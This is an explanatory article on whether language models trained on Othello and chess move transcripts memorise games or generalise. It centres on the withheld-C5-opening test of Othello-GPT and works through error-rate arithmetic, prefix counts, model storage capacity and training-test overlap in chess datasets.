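# Memorisation or generalisation in models trained on game transcripts: withheld-opening tests and what they show

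## Game transcripts, next-move prediction and the rival explanations of legal play

A transcript records a game as a list of moves, with no picture of the board. Language models trained only on transcripts of Othello or chess learn to continue new games with mostly legal moves. It is hard to tell whether a model does this by memorisation, repeating games it has stored, or by generalisation, using something it has learned that carries over to games it never saw. One way to find out is to withhold an opening. The researcher removes every game that starts with a particular first move or line of moves from the training data, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on the removed games. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with one of Othello's four opening moves withheld. The model, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer (the kind of neural network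 behind most current language models), and it still almost always chose legal moves.

The experiment grew out of a dispute about language models in general. Some researchers had argued that a system trained to guess the next word can only memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that reflects no causal model of the process that produced the text. Others saw signs that such systems build a model of that process.

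### What the model receives

A next-token predictor is a model trained to give probabilities for the next symbol in a sequence. For a chatbot, the symbols are words or pieces of words. For a model trained on game transcripts, each symbol is usually a move. Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each square that a player can fill during a game (the board has 64, but four hold discs from the start). Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, gives the start of a typical training example as E3, D3, C4.

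The model receives only the moves, without a board or rules. The square names are for human readers. Inside the model, A4 is symbol number 4 and B4 is symbol number 12, and nothing in the input marks the two squares as neighbours. Li and colleagues also set the model's initial internal code for each symbol to random numbers, so the model has to learn any geometry from the games.

Training runs along the transcript one move at a time. The model reads E3 and spreads its probability over all 60 symbols. The transcript has D3 next, so the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make D3 a little more probable in that place. Then the model reads E3, D3 and the same thing happens with C4. For a transcript of moves $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the quantity

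$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

across all the games. If the games consist of random legal moves, the best possible predictor gives each of the K legal moves a probability of 1/K and every illegal move zero, and Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe Othello-GPT's output in just these terms. White has three legal replies to E3, so the ideal output there is a third each for D3, F3 and F5. Nobody tells the model that A1 is illegal at that point. A1 simply never turns up there. Games between human players teach something slightly different, because people avoid bad moves, and a legal but foolish move can end up with a very low probability.

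Researchers often score such a model by checking whether its most probable move is legal. The top-1 error rate is the share of predictions in which that move is illegal.

### The rules of Othello

Black and White play on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. In the layout that fits Li and colleagues' transcripts, Black has D4 and E5, and White has D5 and E4. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by "outflanking" opposing discs and then flipping them to the player's own colour. To outflank, the player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs, in any of the eight directions, lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player flips every outflanked disc, and the turn passes to the opponent. A player who cannot outflank any discs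 forfeits the turn, but a player who can move must do so. The game ends when neither player can move, which may happen before the board is full.

Black's four possible first moves are therefore C5, D6, E3 and F4. (The Federation's own diagrams swap the centre colours and give C4, D3, E6 and F5, which is the same game seen in a mirror.)

In the opening E3, D3, C4, the disc on D4 changes colour twice, but no symbol in the transcript records either change. Black's move to E3 traps the white disc on E4 against the black one on E5 and turns it black, leaving White with only D5. White then plays D3, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. White now has D3, D4 and D5, Black has E3, E4 and E5, and Black's only legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. Black plays C4, which turns D4 black again. The transcript also doesn't directly show whose turn it is. Its 60-symbol vocabulary has no symbol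 for a forfeited turn, so after a forfeit, counting odd and even moves gives the wrong player.

### Two notations for chess

Chess transcripts in this field mostly use UCI, the notation of the Universal Chess Interface, which lists the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example f1b5, a bishop's move from f1 to b5. The notation does not name the bishop, so a reader has to have followed the game to know which piece stands on f1. When a pawn reaches the far rank and becomes a queen, the move is written with an extra letter, as in e7e8q.

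FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) does the opposite job and describes a position without the moves that led to it. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 it reads:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The long first part of a FEN string lists the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with small letters for black pieces, capitals for white ones and digits for runs of empty squares. The string then gives the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights and the square, if any, for an en passant capture (a special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares). The last two numbers give the moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current full move. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, use a description of this kind as the correct answer in a test. Their models read UCI moves and must fill in 75 labels after each move, 64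 for the squares and 11 for everything else, and a single wrong label makes the whole answer wrong.

Chess players often use "move" to mean a turn by White and a turn by Black together. A ply is one player's turn.

### Prefixes and positions

A prefix is the sequence of moves from the start of a game up to a given point. A position is the arrangement of pieces on the board, plus anything else that determines the legal moves, such as whose turn it is. Much of the argument over withheld openings depends on the fact that the model is given prefixes, while the rules apply to positions.

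Different prefixes can lead to the same position, which is called a transposition. In Othello, the sequences E3, F5, C6, C5, D6 and E3, F5, D6, C5, C6 leave the same discs in the same colours with White to move. Chess needs a more careful definition of "the same position" because players can claim a draw when a position recurs. The forum thread *Draw by repetition in FIDE chess rules* reproduces the international chess federation's 2018 wording, since revised, which requires that the same player has the move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares, and all the possible moves are the same. By that standard, d2d4 d7d5 g1f3 and g1f3 d7d5 d2d4 reach the same position, although their FEN strings differ because only the second sequence ends with a pawn move, which resets the halfmove counter.

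The game tree is all legal games drawn as branches from the starting position. Each prefix has its own place in the tree, so a position that can be reached by many move orders appears many times. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) roughly estimates that Othello has 10^58 possible games, assuming about ten legal moves per turn and 58 turns, but only 10^28 possible positions. A pattern of discs is a possible, or reachable, position only if some sequence of legal moves from the normal start can produce it. For example, a board with two separate blocks of discs is not reachable, because each new disc has to touch one already there.

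Test games can also be unfamiliar in more than one sense. If a researcher generates random games, trains a model on most of them and holds back the rest, the held-back games are unseen but in-distribution, because they come from the same source as the training games. Out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs from the training data in a stated way. Walker and Lyons train on ten million games by human players, then test on further human games and on games in which a program picks uniformly among the legal moves at every ply. They warn that a good score on the human games may reflect memorised openings, common tactical motifs or likely arrangements of pieces. A withheld opening is a much narrower shift. In Li and colleagues' version, only the first move is new, and the later moves come from the same random play as in the training games.

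### Why researchers use games

In Othello and chess, a short program can list every legal next move and reconstruct the true position at every step, whereas nobody can list every acceptable next word in ordinary text. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that the program can check whether a model's move is legal even when it differs from the one in the transcript.

Test games are also easy to generate. Li and colleagues generated 20 million random Othello games for training and nearly 3.8 million more for validation. Because they chose the training games, they could decide exactly what the model would never see, which is impossible with a general-purpose language model whose training data is secret. The drawback is that a game is a very well-defined setting. Li notes in *The Gradient* that the Othello board captures everything about the past moves that affects which moves are legal next, whereas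 researchers know at best a small part of the corresponding state for a real language model.

### Four explanations of legal play

Sequence memorisation means choosing a move by recalling a stored training game with the same prefix. On an unseen game, this works only while the moves so far match some training game. After that, the model has no stored game to recall, and its moves should be legal no more often than guesses. When an opening is withheld from training, the match fails at the first move, so a model that relies on exact recall should have a high error rate for the rest of the game.

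The model might also recall more loosely, copying the continuation of a stored game that only resembles the current one. Suppose it has stored E3, D3, C4 and is now given E3, F3. Black's legal moves are C5, D6, F4 and G3, so the copied C4 is illegal. If the stored game had continued with C5, the copied move would have been legal. For unseen games, this explanation predicts that the model will do well where the change in the move list leaves the relevant discs alone and badly where it flips them, with more errors the further the game is from anything in training. It is also harder to refute with a withheld opening, because a game with a new first move can share most of its later moves with a stored one.

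A local heuristic is a shortcut that uses part of the move list or board and is right in most positions but not all. The 2024 LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* offers several candidates. One is that a legal move must be next to an occupied square. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient. After E3, D3, there are 14 empty squares next to a disc, and Black can legally play on only five of them. Another candidate is the number of moves played, which is a useful clue because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and often legal late. Many weak shortcuts like these could together give a very low error rate. They don't depend on any particular opening, so a model built on them should do almost as well on withheld openings as on those it was trained on. Its mistakes should be concentrated in rare positions where the shortcuts conflict with the rules,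 and a test source that makes such positions common should raise the error rate.

When people say that a model has learned the game, most mean that it tracks state. The model works out the current position from the moves, then uses that position to choose the next move. In Othello, the second step means finding the empty squares where a new disc would outflank the opponent's discs. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) formally defines the first step for chess. The input is a starting board and a list of UCI moves, and the output is the resulting board, or a null state if any move was illegal. A model that tracks state accurately should handle new prefixes as well as familiar ones, and randomly generated games as well as grandmaster games. It should also give the same set of legal moves for any two prefixes that reach the same position. In practice, tracking may be imperfect,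 and errors could build up over a long game. A model also doesn't need the whole board to choose a legal move, because, as *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next.

On an ordinary unseen game, good heuristics and accurate state tracking predict nearly the same thing, so a test needs awkward positions to separate them. The two explanations may also be compatible. Singh and colleagues summarise earlier work on Othello-GPT as pointing to a two-step procedure, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then derives the legal moves. The LessWrong post accepts this procedure but conjectures that heuristics carry out both steps. It describes one rule that applies when a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.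 The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. A commenter under the post gives a reason to expect such heuristics, which is that updating the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Such a model would be tracking the board by using heuristics, and counting its legal moves could not show which of the two descriptions fits it better.

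## The withheld-opening experiment on Othello

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT several times on different games, and they base their evidence against memorisation on a comparison of two of these models. The model trained on random games with all four openings had a top-1 error rate of 0.01%, while the one trained on random games that never began with C5 had an error rate of 0.02%. The paper gives the C5 test only one paragraph, so readers have to partly reconstruct how well the model did on games that begin with C5.

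### The training games

Li and colleagues call their two ordinary sets of games "championship" and "synthetic". The championship set combines 7,605 human games from one online archive with 132,921 from another. Li and colleagues split these at random 8:2, which gives about 112,000 games for training and 28,000 for validation (checking the model on games kept out of training). The synthetic set is the 20 million random games, with its own validation set.

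The paper describes the synthetic games in two ways that don't quite agree. In one sentence they consist of "legal but otherwise random moves". In another, they come from "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree", where a leaf is a finished game at the end of a branch. If a program picks uniformly among the legal moves at every ply, and there are $K_t$ of them at ply $t$, a particular game turns up with probability

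$$\prod_{t} \frac{1}{K_t}$$

so games in which the players had few choices come up more often than games in which they had many. If the program samples leaves uniformly, every finished game is equally likely. Suppose a player can choose move A, after which only one game is possible, or move B, after which three are possible. A program that picks random moves plays A half the time. A program that picks random finished games plays A a quarter of the time.

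The training games were much more likely generated by playing random moves than by sampling uniformly from the leaves of the game tree. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which shares an author (Martin Wattenberg) with the original paper and uses its model, describes the moves as uniformly chosen. The direct way to sample leaves uniformly would require knowing how many finished games follow from each move, and nobody has those counts for a tree of something like 10^58 games. A model trained on uniformly sampled leaves would also learn to favour moves that lead to more games, whereas Singh and colleagues describe Othello-GPT as giving each legal move equal probability.

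Either way, a quarter of the games begin with C5. Rotating the board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either long diagonal, leaves the starting position unchanged and moves C5 to a different one of the other three openings. The same number of finished games therefore begins with each opening.

### The model and its score on ordinary games

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, and the model passes 512 numbers for each move from one layer to the next. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained a similar eight-layer network on checkers and report that their deeper models have about 25 million weights.

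Li and colleagues computed the top-1 error rate, which is how often a model's top prediction was an illegal move, over every prefix of every validation game. The model trained on synthetic games had an error rate of 0.01%. A full game has 60 moves, and therefore 59 predictions after the first move, so this is about one illegal prediction in every 170 games. The model trained on championship games had an error rate of 5.17%, or about three illegal predictions per game. A randomly initialised, untrained network had an error rate of 93.29%.

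Human games follow the same rules as random ones, so the difference in rules cannot explain the gap between the 0.01% and 5.17% error rates. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a summary of the paper posted on the LessWrong forum, first suggested that the network was too small to learn both legality and good strategy. Its author later called this a substantial error and said that the amount of data was the more likely cause, as the synthetic training set is nearly 180 times the size of the championship one. A small replication, *othello gpt 0* (2025), suggests that random games can teach legality with much less data. It trained a network of 6 million weights on 2 million random games, leaving out games with forfeited turns, and got an error rate of 0.03%. That is still far more than the 112,000 games in the championship set. None of these reports trained a network on 112,000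 random games, which would separate the effect of quantity from the effect of human style.

### Removing C5

A model with a 0.01% error rate might have memorised its training games. To check, Li and colleagues replaced the synthetic training set with a "skewed" one that leaves out every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. The skewed set has 20 million games, the same number as the original, so each of the three remaining openings appears about 6.7 million times instead of about 5 million.

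The skewed training set still contained C5, but never as the first move. Players fill most of the board by the end of a game, so C5 appears later in most transcripts that begin with D6, E3 or F4. The model therefore had to process games whose moves were all in its training data, but whose first move had never come first there.

The model's error rate was 0.02%. Li and colleagues conclude that "pure sequence memorization cannot explain its performance", because the model had seen none of the test sequences. They add in a footnote that other move orders can still lead to some of the same boards, but that they aimed to rule out memorisation of the input, which consists only of moves.

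### Which games the 0.02% covers

Li and colleagues do not say plainly which games they used to measure the 0.02%. They write that the skewed set replaces "the training set of the synthetic dataset", which suggests that the validation set stayed as it was, with all four openings in equal shares. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also says the test used a standard, non-skewed dataset. The LessWrong summary likewise describes the test as covering the full range of legal positions. But both are interpretations of the same short paragraph in Li and colleagues' paper.

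The phrase "these test sequences" could also mean a special test set in which every game opens C5, or games that Li and colleagues held back from the skewed set itself. In the latter case, the test would contain no C5 games, and the 0.02% would not measure how the model handles the missing opening. This last reading fits the paper's wording badly, because Li and colleagues present the number as a test of whether the model can handle games it could not have memorised.

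If the test games have all four openings, 0.02% is an average over one unfamiliar branch and three familiar ones. Write $e_{C5}$ for the error rate on games that open C5 and $e_{rest}$ for the error rate on the others. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,e_{C5} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,e_{rest} = 0.02\%$$

Suppose the model does as well on the three familiar openings as the ordinary model did, so that $e_{rest}$ is 0.01%. Then $e_{C5}$ is 4 × 0.02% − 3 × 0.01%, or 0.05%. That is five times the error on familiar openings, though still only one illegal choice in 2,000.

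The paper rounds both numbers to two decimal places, which matters a great deal for numbers this small. The 0.02% could be anything from 0.015% to 0.025%, and the 0.01% anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. The error on C5 games could therefore be anywhere from 0.015%, where the missing opening makes no difference, to 0.085%, where it makes errors seventeen times as common.

| Games in the test | Error rate on games that open C5 |
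|---|---|
| All four openings in equal shares | About 0.05%, or 0.015% to 0.085% with rounding |
| Only games that open C5 | 0.02% |
| Only games that open D6, E3 or F4 | Not measured |

The 0.05% figure also assumes that the skewed model has the same error rate as the ordinary one on familiar openings. The two are separate training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the error rate varies between runs. Without this assumption, the error rate on C5 games could still be no higher than 4 × 0.025%, or 0.1%, even if the model made all its mistakes on those games.

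The model therefore did well on C5 games under any interpretation in which they were tested. But Yetman's description of it as "just as successful" as the ordinary model is stronger than the results support, because a fivefold rise in errors on C5 games would be easy to miss in an average where three-quarters of the games are familiar.

The same average does show that, with all four openings in the test, the model's top choice was legal after every prefix of up to three moves that begins with C5, although it had never seen any of those prefixes. Every C5 game starts with the same one-move prefix, so the model's top choice after it is always the same. If that choice were illegal, the model would make at least one error in every 59 predictions on C5 games, which would raise the overall error rate to 0.4%. White has three legal replies to C5, and an illegal choice after any one of them would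 raise the overall rate to at least 0.14%. After those replies Black has five, five and four legal moves, which makes fourteen different three-move prefixes. Even the rarest of these begins one C5 game in fifteen, and an illegal choice after it would add 0.028% to the overall rate. All of these figures are above the 0.025% that the paper's rounding permits.

### What the missing opening rules out

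A model that relies on exact recall has no matching training game to draw on in a C5 game. If it did no better there than the untrained network, its error rate would be about 93% on a quarter of the test games and about 23% overall. Even if it guessed right nine times in ten on C5 games, the overall rate would be 2.5%, more than a hundred times what Li and colleagues measured. If the test included C5 games, exact recall of whole prefixes can't explain their result.

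Recall that ignores the first move works better than one might expect, because the openings C5 and D6 lead to nearly identical positions. Each traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black, so the positions differ only in where the new disc stands. White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6 in both cases. E3 and F4 are similarly paired, with D3, F3 and F5 as White's legal replies. A model that ignored the first move of a C5 game and looked up the rest would find matches among its 6.7 million stored D6 games, and any reply it copied from them would be legal.

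It could often get further than that. Black's legal moves are F3, F4, F5, F6 and F7 after both C5, E6 and D6, E6. If White replies C4 instead, Black again has five legal moves, and they are the same after either opening. The legal moves differ if White replies C6. Black can then play B6, C5, E3 or F4 after D6, but C7, D6, E3 or F4 after C5. A copied E3 or F4 would still be legal after C5, C6, but a copied C5 or B6 would not, because C5 is already occupied and B6 would outflank nothing.

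Removing C5 therefore has little effect on a model that recalls games from the second move onwards. It would still be unclear how such a model copes deep into a game, where the moves match no stored game either, but this is equally unclear for test games that open D6. A model with looser recall could also draw on the D6 games, and a modest rise in errors on C5 games would be consistent with that. Withholding C5 and D6 together would be a harder test, because no remaining game would have C4, C6 or E6 as its second move.

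Local heuristics and state tracking both work almost as well after the withheld opening, C5, because neither depends on a particular opening. Heuristics might do slightly worse if some of them rely on patterns that are rare after the other openings, and state tracking might do slightly worse because the model was not trained on games that begin with C5.

Both explanations are consistent with an error rate of 0.015% and with one of 0.085%, so measuring the average more precisely would not help much to distinguish them, but recording where the errors occur might.

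### Yetman's argument against a look-up table

Yetman, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, uses the C5 result in a more general argument about language models. He asks whether their behaviour comes partly from processing internal representations or entirely from memorisation and table look-up. By a look-up table, he means a list of inputs matched with outputs, from which the system retrieves answers without having to generate them. He grants that pure look-up is a serious possibility, because any finite function that a system could compute using representations could also be written out as a table, and a network with very many weights might hold a very large table.

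A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them can work it out. We can therefore test which kind of system a model is by giving it inputs that could not be in its table. The skewed training set did not give Othello-GPT the input-output pairs that a look-up table would need for C5 games, but the model still chose legal moves. Yetman concludes that a look-up table is implausible in this case and argues that, since there is no other serious alternative, the model is probably using representations.

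The strength of this argument depends on what the table is supposed to list. If each entry is a whole prefix, Yetman is right, and a rough calculation supports him independently of the C5 test. If a random game offers about ten legal moves at each of 58 turns, it takes around 193 bits to write down (58 × log₂ 10), so twenty million such games take 3.9 billion bits. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights has 0.8 billion bits. Othello-GPT could not store all its training games in full even if it used all its weights for storage. It could still store many early prefixes, so the C5 test is not redundant.

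But a table might list the moves from the second onwards, or the last few moves and the ply number. Many of those entries would remain after C5 was removed. Yetman's claim that the model "had no access" to the relevant pairs is true only of a table that requires an exact match from the first move.

Yetman considers a version of this objection based on fuzzy hash tables, which group stored inputs by shared features and retrieve the answer for the closest group. His example is a program that translates English words into French by matching pairs of letters. If it has stored "kitten" with "chaton" and is given "kitty", it matches the new word to the "kitten" group and returns "chaton", a sensible answer for a word it has never seen. Yetman replies that this is not an alternative to his view, because the groups are themselves learned representations of features of the input. He gives a similar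 reply to a second objection, that language models are merely compressed copies of their training text, arguing that compression may be how a model comes to form representations.

This reply works for Yetman's question, which is whether there are representations of any kind. He explicitly takes no position on what they are about. The reply does much less to show whether Othello-GPT learned the game. A model that treated a C5 game as if it were a D6 game would represent the moves after the first, which is enough for a representation in this generous sense, but it would not track what was on the board. Yetman's argument rules out exact recall as an explanation, but it does not separate approximate recall from state tracking, because it counts both as involving representations.

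Yetman acknowledges that heuristics are harder to rule out. Later in the same paper, he imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn or followed a habit, such as taking every right turn, that happens to lead to the school. Her arrival alone doesn't show which method she used. Yetman concludes that no behaviour, however flexible it looks, is enough on its own to show that a model uses representations, and that researchers have to examine what happens inside it. By his standard, the legal moves after C5 make exact look-up very unlikely but don't rule out heuristics.

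### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have followed up the C5 result since Li and colleagues reported it in 2022. Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient the following year repeats the 0.01% and 93.29% figures but doesn't mention the skewed set. A brief search found no replication of the C5 test, and no other experiment on Othello, checkers or chess that withholds an opening. The replication in *othello gpt 0* covers only the ordinary result.

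Some later work changes the games in other ways. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) takes a model trained on human Othello games and tests it on random ones. After 15 random moves, the model's next move is legal 88% of the time. The 12% error rate at this point in the game is not directly comparable with an average over whole games, but it is far higher than the missing C5 opening could have caused. In this test, the later moves also come from a different source. According to the paper, memorised surface statistics may help the model at the beginning of a game. *MetaOthello* (2026) changes the rules, training transformers on several variants of Othello at once. It finds that the models share representations where the variants overlap and separate them only where the rules conflict.

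The most similar experiment in another game is the one on checkers by Joshi and colleagues. They generated 16 million synthetic games by choosing uniformly among the next moves, collected 22,607 human games, and kept 1% of each set for testing, so no opening was missing from training. Their network had a harder task than Othello-GPT because it had to predict transcripts one character at a time. Unlike in Othello, training on human games gave better results than training on synthetic ones. Networks with four and eight layers trained on human games generated sequences with 90% and 99% legal moves, respectively. Networks trained on the far larger synthetic set produced very few valid games even after 600,000 training steps. This may be partly due to the scoring, which rejects an entire generated game for one wrong character. Still, a withheld-opening test in checkers would first require a model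 that plays legally after the openings it has seen.

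## How much of an ordinary test game has been seen in training

The ordinary Othello-GPT's 0.01% error rate is strong evidence against exact recall, even though no opening was withheld from its training. A random test game soon departs from every game in the training set, and after that a model that looks up whole prefixes would have no match. How soon depends on how many prefixes exist at each ply.

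### Counting Othello prefixes

Programmers who write Othello engines count the possible move sequences to check their code, because a mistake in the rules produces a wrong total. Yamana's *Egaroucid Technical Explanation* lists these totals up to ply 15. Brobecker's *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* (2006) gives the same totals up to ply 9 but 228 fewer sequences at ply 10, probably because Yamana's total still includes games that ended after nine moves. Yamana's main list also counts a forfeited turn as a ply, unlike Othello-GPT's transcripts, but ignoring forfeits changes the total at ply 10 by only 136.

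Suppose that all $K_d$ prefixes of $d$ moves are equally likely. With $N$ training games, the chance that a given test prefix also occurs in training is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K_d}\right)^{N} \approx 1-e^{-N/K_d}$$

With 20 million training games, this gives the following figures.

| Ply | Possible prefixes | Training games per prefix | Chance that a test prefix was seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5,000,000 | 100% |
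| 2 | 12 | 1,670,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 56 | 357,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 244 | 82,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,396 | 14,300 | 100% |
| 6 | 8,200 | 2,440 | 100% |
| 7 | 55,092 | 363 | 100% |
| 8 | 390,216 | 51 | 100% |
| 9 | 3,005,288 | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 24,571,284 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 11 | 212,258,800 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 12 | 1,939,886,636 | 0.01 | 1% |

The chances add up to about 9.7, so a typical test game shares its first nine or ten moves with at least one training game. The model makes 59 predictions in a full game, and about 49 of them follow a prefix that is not in the training games. Each further move multiplies the number of prefixes by about nine, so ten times as many training games would lengthen the shared beginning by only about one move.

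Random play doesn't make all prefixes equally likely. Of the fourteen three-move prefixes that begin with C5, for example, some turn up in one C5 game in 15 and others in one in 12. These differences build up over the first ten plies, so training is more likely to miss some rare nine-move prefixes and more likely to include some common eleven-move ones. This barely changes the number of predictions that follow an unseen prefix, which would be 50 if training had included none of the ten-move prefixes and about 49 if it had included all of them.

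A model that relied on whole-prefix recall would therefore have to guess about 49 of its 59 predictions. If it guessed no better than the untrained network, its overall error rate would be 78%. Even if 99 in 100 of its guesses were legal, the rate would be 0.84%, more than eighty times the rate Li and colleagues measured. Even if all of Othello-GPT's mistakes came after unseen prefixes, its error rate there was at most 0.018%, allowing for rounding.

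### What a withheld opening adds

In a game that opens C5, none of the 59 prefixes appear in the skewed training set, so withholding C5 adds about ten predictions per C5 game that follow an unseen prefix. If the test games include all four openings, the overall share of such predictions rises only from about 84% to about 88%.

More importantly, a test game with a withheld opening no longer shares a long beginning with a training game. In an ordinary test game, a model could in principle recall which moves were legal at ply 9 and adjust for the few moves played since. This would help less as the game went on, but it might help for quite a while. In a C5 game, the model has no stored beginning to recall, although if it ignored the first move it could still match the game to D6 games from the second move onwards. Most of what a withheld opening tests beyond a random split is therefore in the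 first dozen or so predictions, and a separate error rate for each ply would measure this better than an average over the whole game.

Every C5 game is a reflection or rotation of a game that opens D6, E3 or F4, so a model that recognised symmetrical games as equivalent could still rely on recall after the C5 games were removed. In an ordinary test, recognising symmetry would be like having four times as much training data, which lengthens the shared beginning by less than one move. In the C5 test, it would restore everything that Li and colleagues removed. But Othello-GPT's input doesn't mark which squares are neighbours, so the model would first have to learn how the reflections and rotations work, which goes beyond recalling stored games.

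### Whether the training games fit in the model

The earlier comparison between the size of the training games and the size of the model's weights can be stricter, because a model can't use every bit of its weights for storage. The estimate of 193 bits per random game is also slightly too high. It assumed ten legal moves at every turn, but turns with few choices lower the total more than turns with many choices raise it. The first ten moves, for instance, take about 25 bits to specify rather than 33. At a round 180 bits per game, 20 million games take 3.6 billion bits.

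Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of this kind of information a transformer can hold. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights) on strings of symbols drawn uniformly at random, so the models had no pattern to learn and could improve only by storing the strings. They calculated how many bits each model's predictions saved in encoding the training data. As the amount of data grew, the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits in a weight are not available for storage.

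Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, which gives it a capacity of about 90 million bits. Storing all the training games would take forty times that. Using its entire capacity, the model could store either about half a million complete games, which is 2.5% of the training set, or 4.5 bits of every game, which is about a move and a half.

This calculation extends the measurement slightly beyond the largest model in the experiment and assumes that Othello moves are as easy to store as random symbols. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, since training may not find the best weights, though they cite an earlier estimate of only about 2 bits per parameter. Storing the games as a tree, with each shared beginning recorded only once, would save about 23 bits per game, but none of these points comes close to making up a factor of forty.

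The 180-bit figure also underestimates the storage that memorisation would need, because it covers only recording which legal move came next when the legal moves are already known. A model that had learned only that no square appears twice would need up to $\log_2 60!$, or about 272 bits, for a full game. A model that memorised games instead of learning the rules could therefore store even fewer games than the calculation suggests.

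The argument rules out a verbatim copy of the training set, but the model could still store a table of early positions. Recording which of the fifty-odd empty squares are legal takes about 29 bits per prefix, so a table covering all 455,220 prefixes of up to eight moves would need about 13 million bits, a seventh of the model's capacity. Adding the nine-move prefixes would take another 88 million bits and exceed that capacity. Short fragments that recur in many games take even less space, because one stored copy serves for all of them. The model therefore has ample room for local patterns that indicate which moves are usually legal.

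The same arithmetic may help explain why the model trained on human games did so much worse. Its 112,000 training games take up at most about 20 million bits, less than a quarter of its capacity, so it could have stored all of them. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full, and began to generalise only once the data exceeded that capacity. By that standard, the human training set was too small to force the model to generalise. The small replication trained on 2 million random games, which rarely chose an illegal move, had about 17 times more data than it could store. This explanation is only a conjecture for Othello, because human games also differ from random ones in style.

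### Overlap in human chess games

Random Othello games spread across the game tree, whereas human chess games cluster in known openings. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, found that the popularity of opening sequences follows a power law, with a few sequences accounting for a large share of games and most being rare. The exponent increases with depth, so very popular sequences become scarcer as the game goes on.

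Two research groups measured how much this crowding makes chess test games overlap with training games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained models on positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and tested them on positions from another month's games and from chess puzzles. Walker and Lyons compared their test games with 9.95 million training games.

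| Test data | Prefixes also in training | Positions also in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 1,000 human games | Not measured | 14.7% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 10,000 puzzles | Not measured | 1.33% |
| Walker and Lyons, 10,000 human games | 17.24% | 22.52% |
| Walker and Lyons, 10,000 random games | 1.22% | 2.33% |

The two percentages for positions in human games are not directly comparable. Ruoss and colleagues discard duplicate boards, so the starting position probably counts only once in their test set, whereas Walker and Lyons count it once for each game. Walker and Lyons also ignore the move counters when matching positions. In their figures, more test positions than prefixes also appear in the training data, because different move orders can reach the same position.

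Walker and Lyons's totals imply that a human test game follows some training game for an average of about 11 plies. That is slightly longer than the shared beginning in random Othello, even though chess offers many more moves and the chess training set is half the size. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft Results* lists 119 million possible chess sequences of six plies and 69 trillion of ten. If all sequences of a given length were equally likely, ten million training games would include about 8% of the six-ply prefixes in a test set and one in seven million of the ten-ply prefixes. Walker and Lyons's random test games are much closer to this case, diverging from the human training games after an average of about three plies.

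Human games also vary much more around the average than random Othello games, where almost every test game diverges from every training game within a few plies of ply 10. Five of Walker and Lyons's 10,000 human test games completely duplicated training games, even though every game had at least ten full moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, generated 50 games by repeatedly picking one of a chess engine's three best moves and looked up the positions in a database of 2.7 million master games. They report that the games were novel beyond move nine, or 18 plies, but warn that players know some modern main lines more than thirty moves deep.

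Games played by programs can overlap too. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of chess-trained language models, reports that about 9% of positions overlapped between 1,050 games that the chess engine Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself without a book of prepared openings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) compared games played by a model with the 16 million human games it was trained on. In a random sample of 100, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn (20 plies). The model was therefore not just reciting complete games, but the check doesn't show how much it relied on recall before that point.

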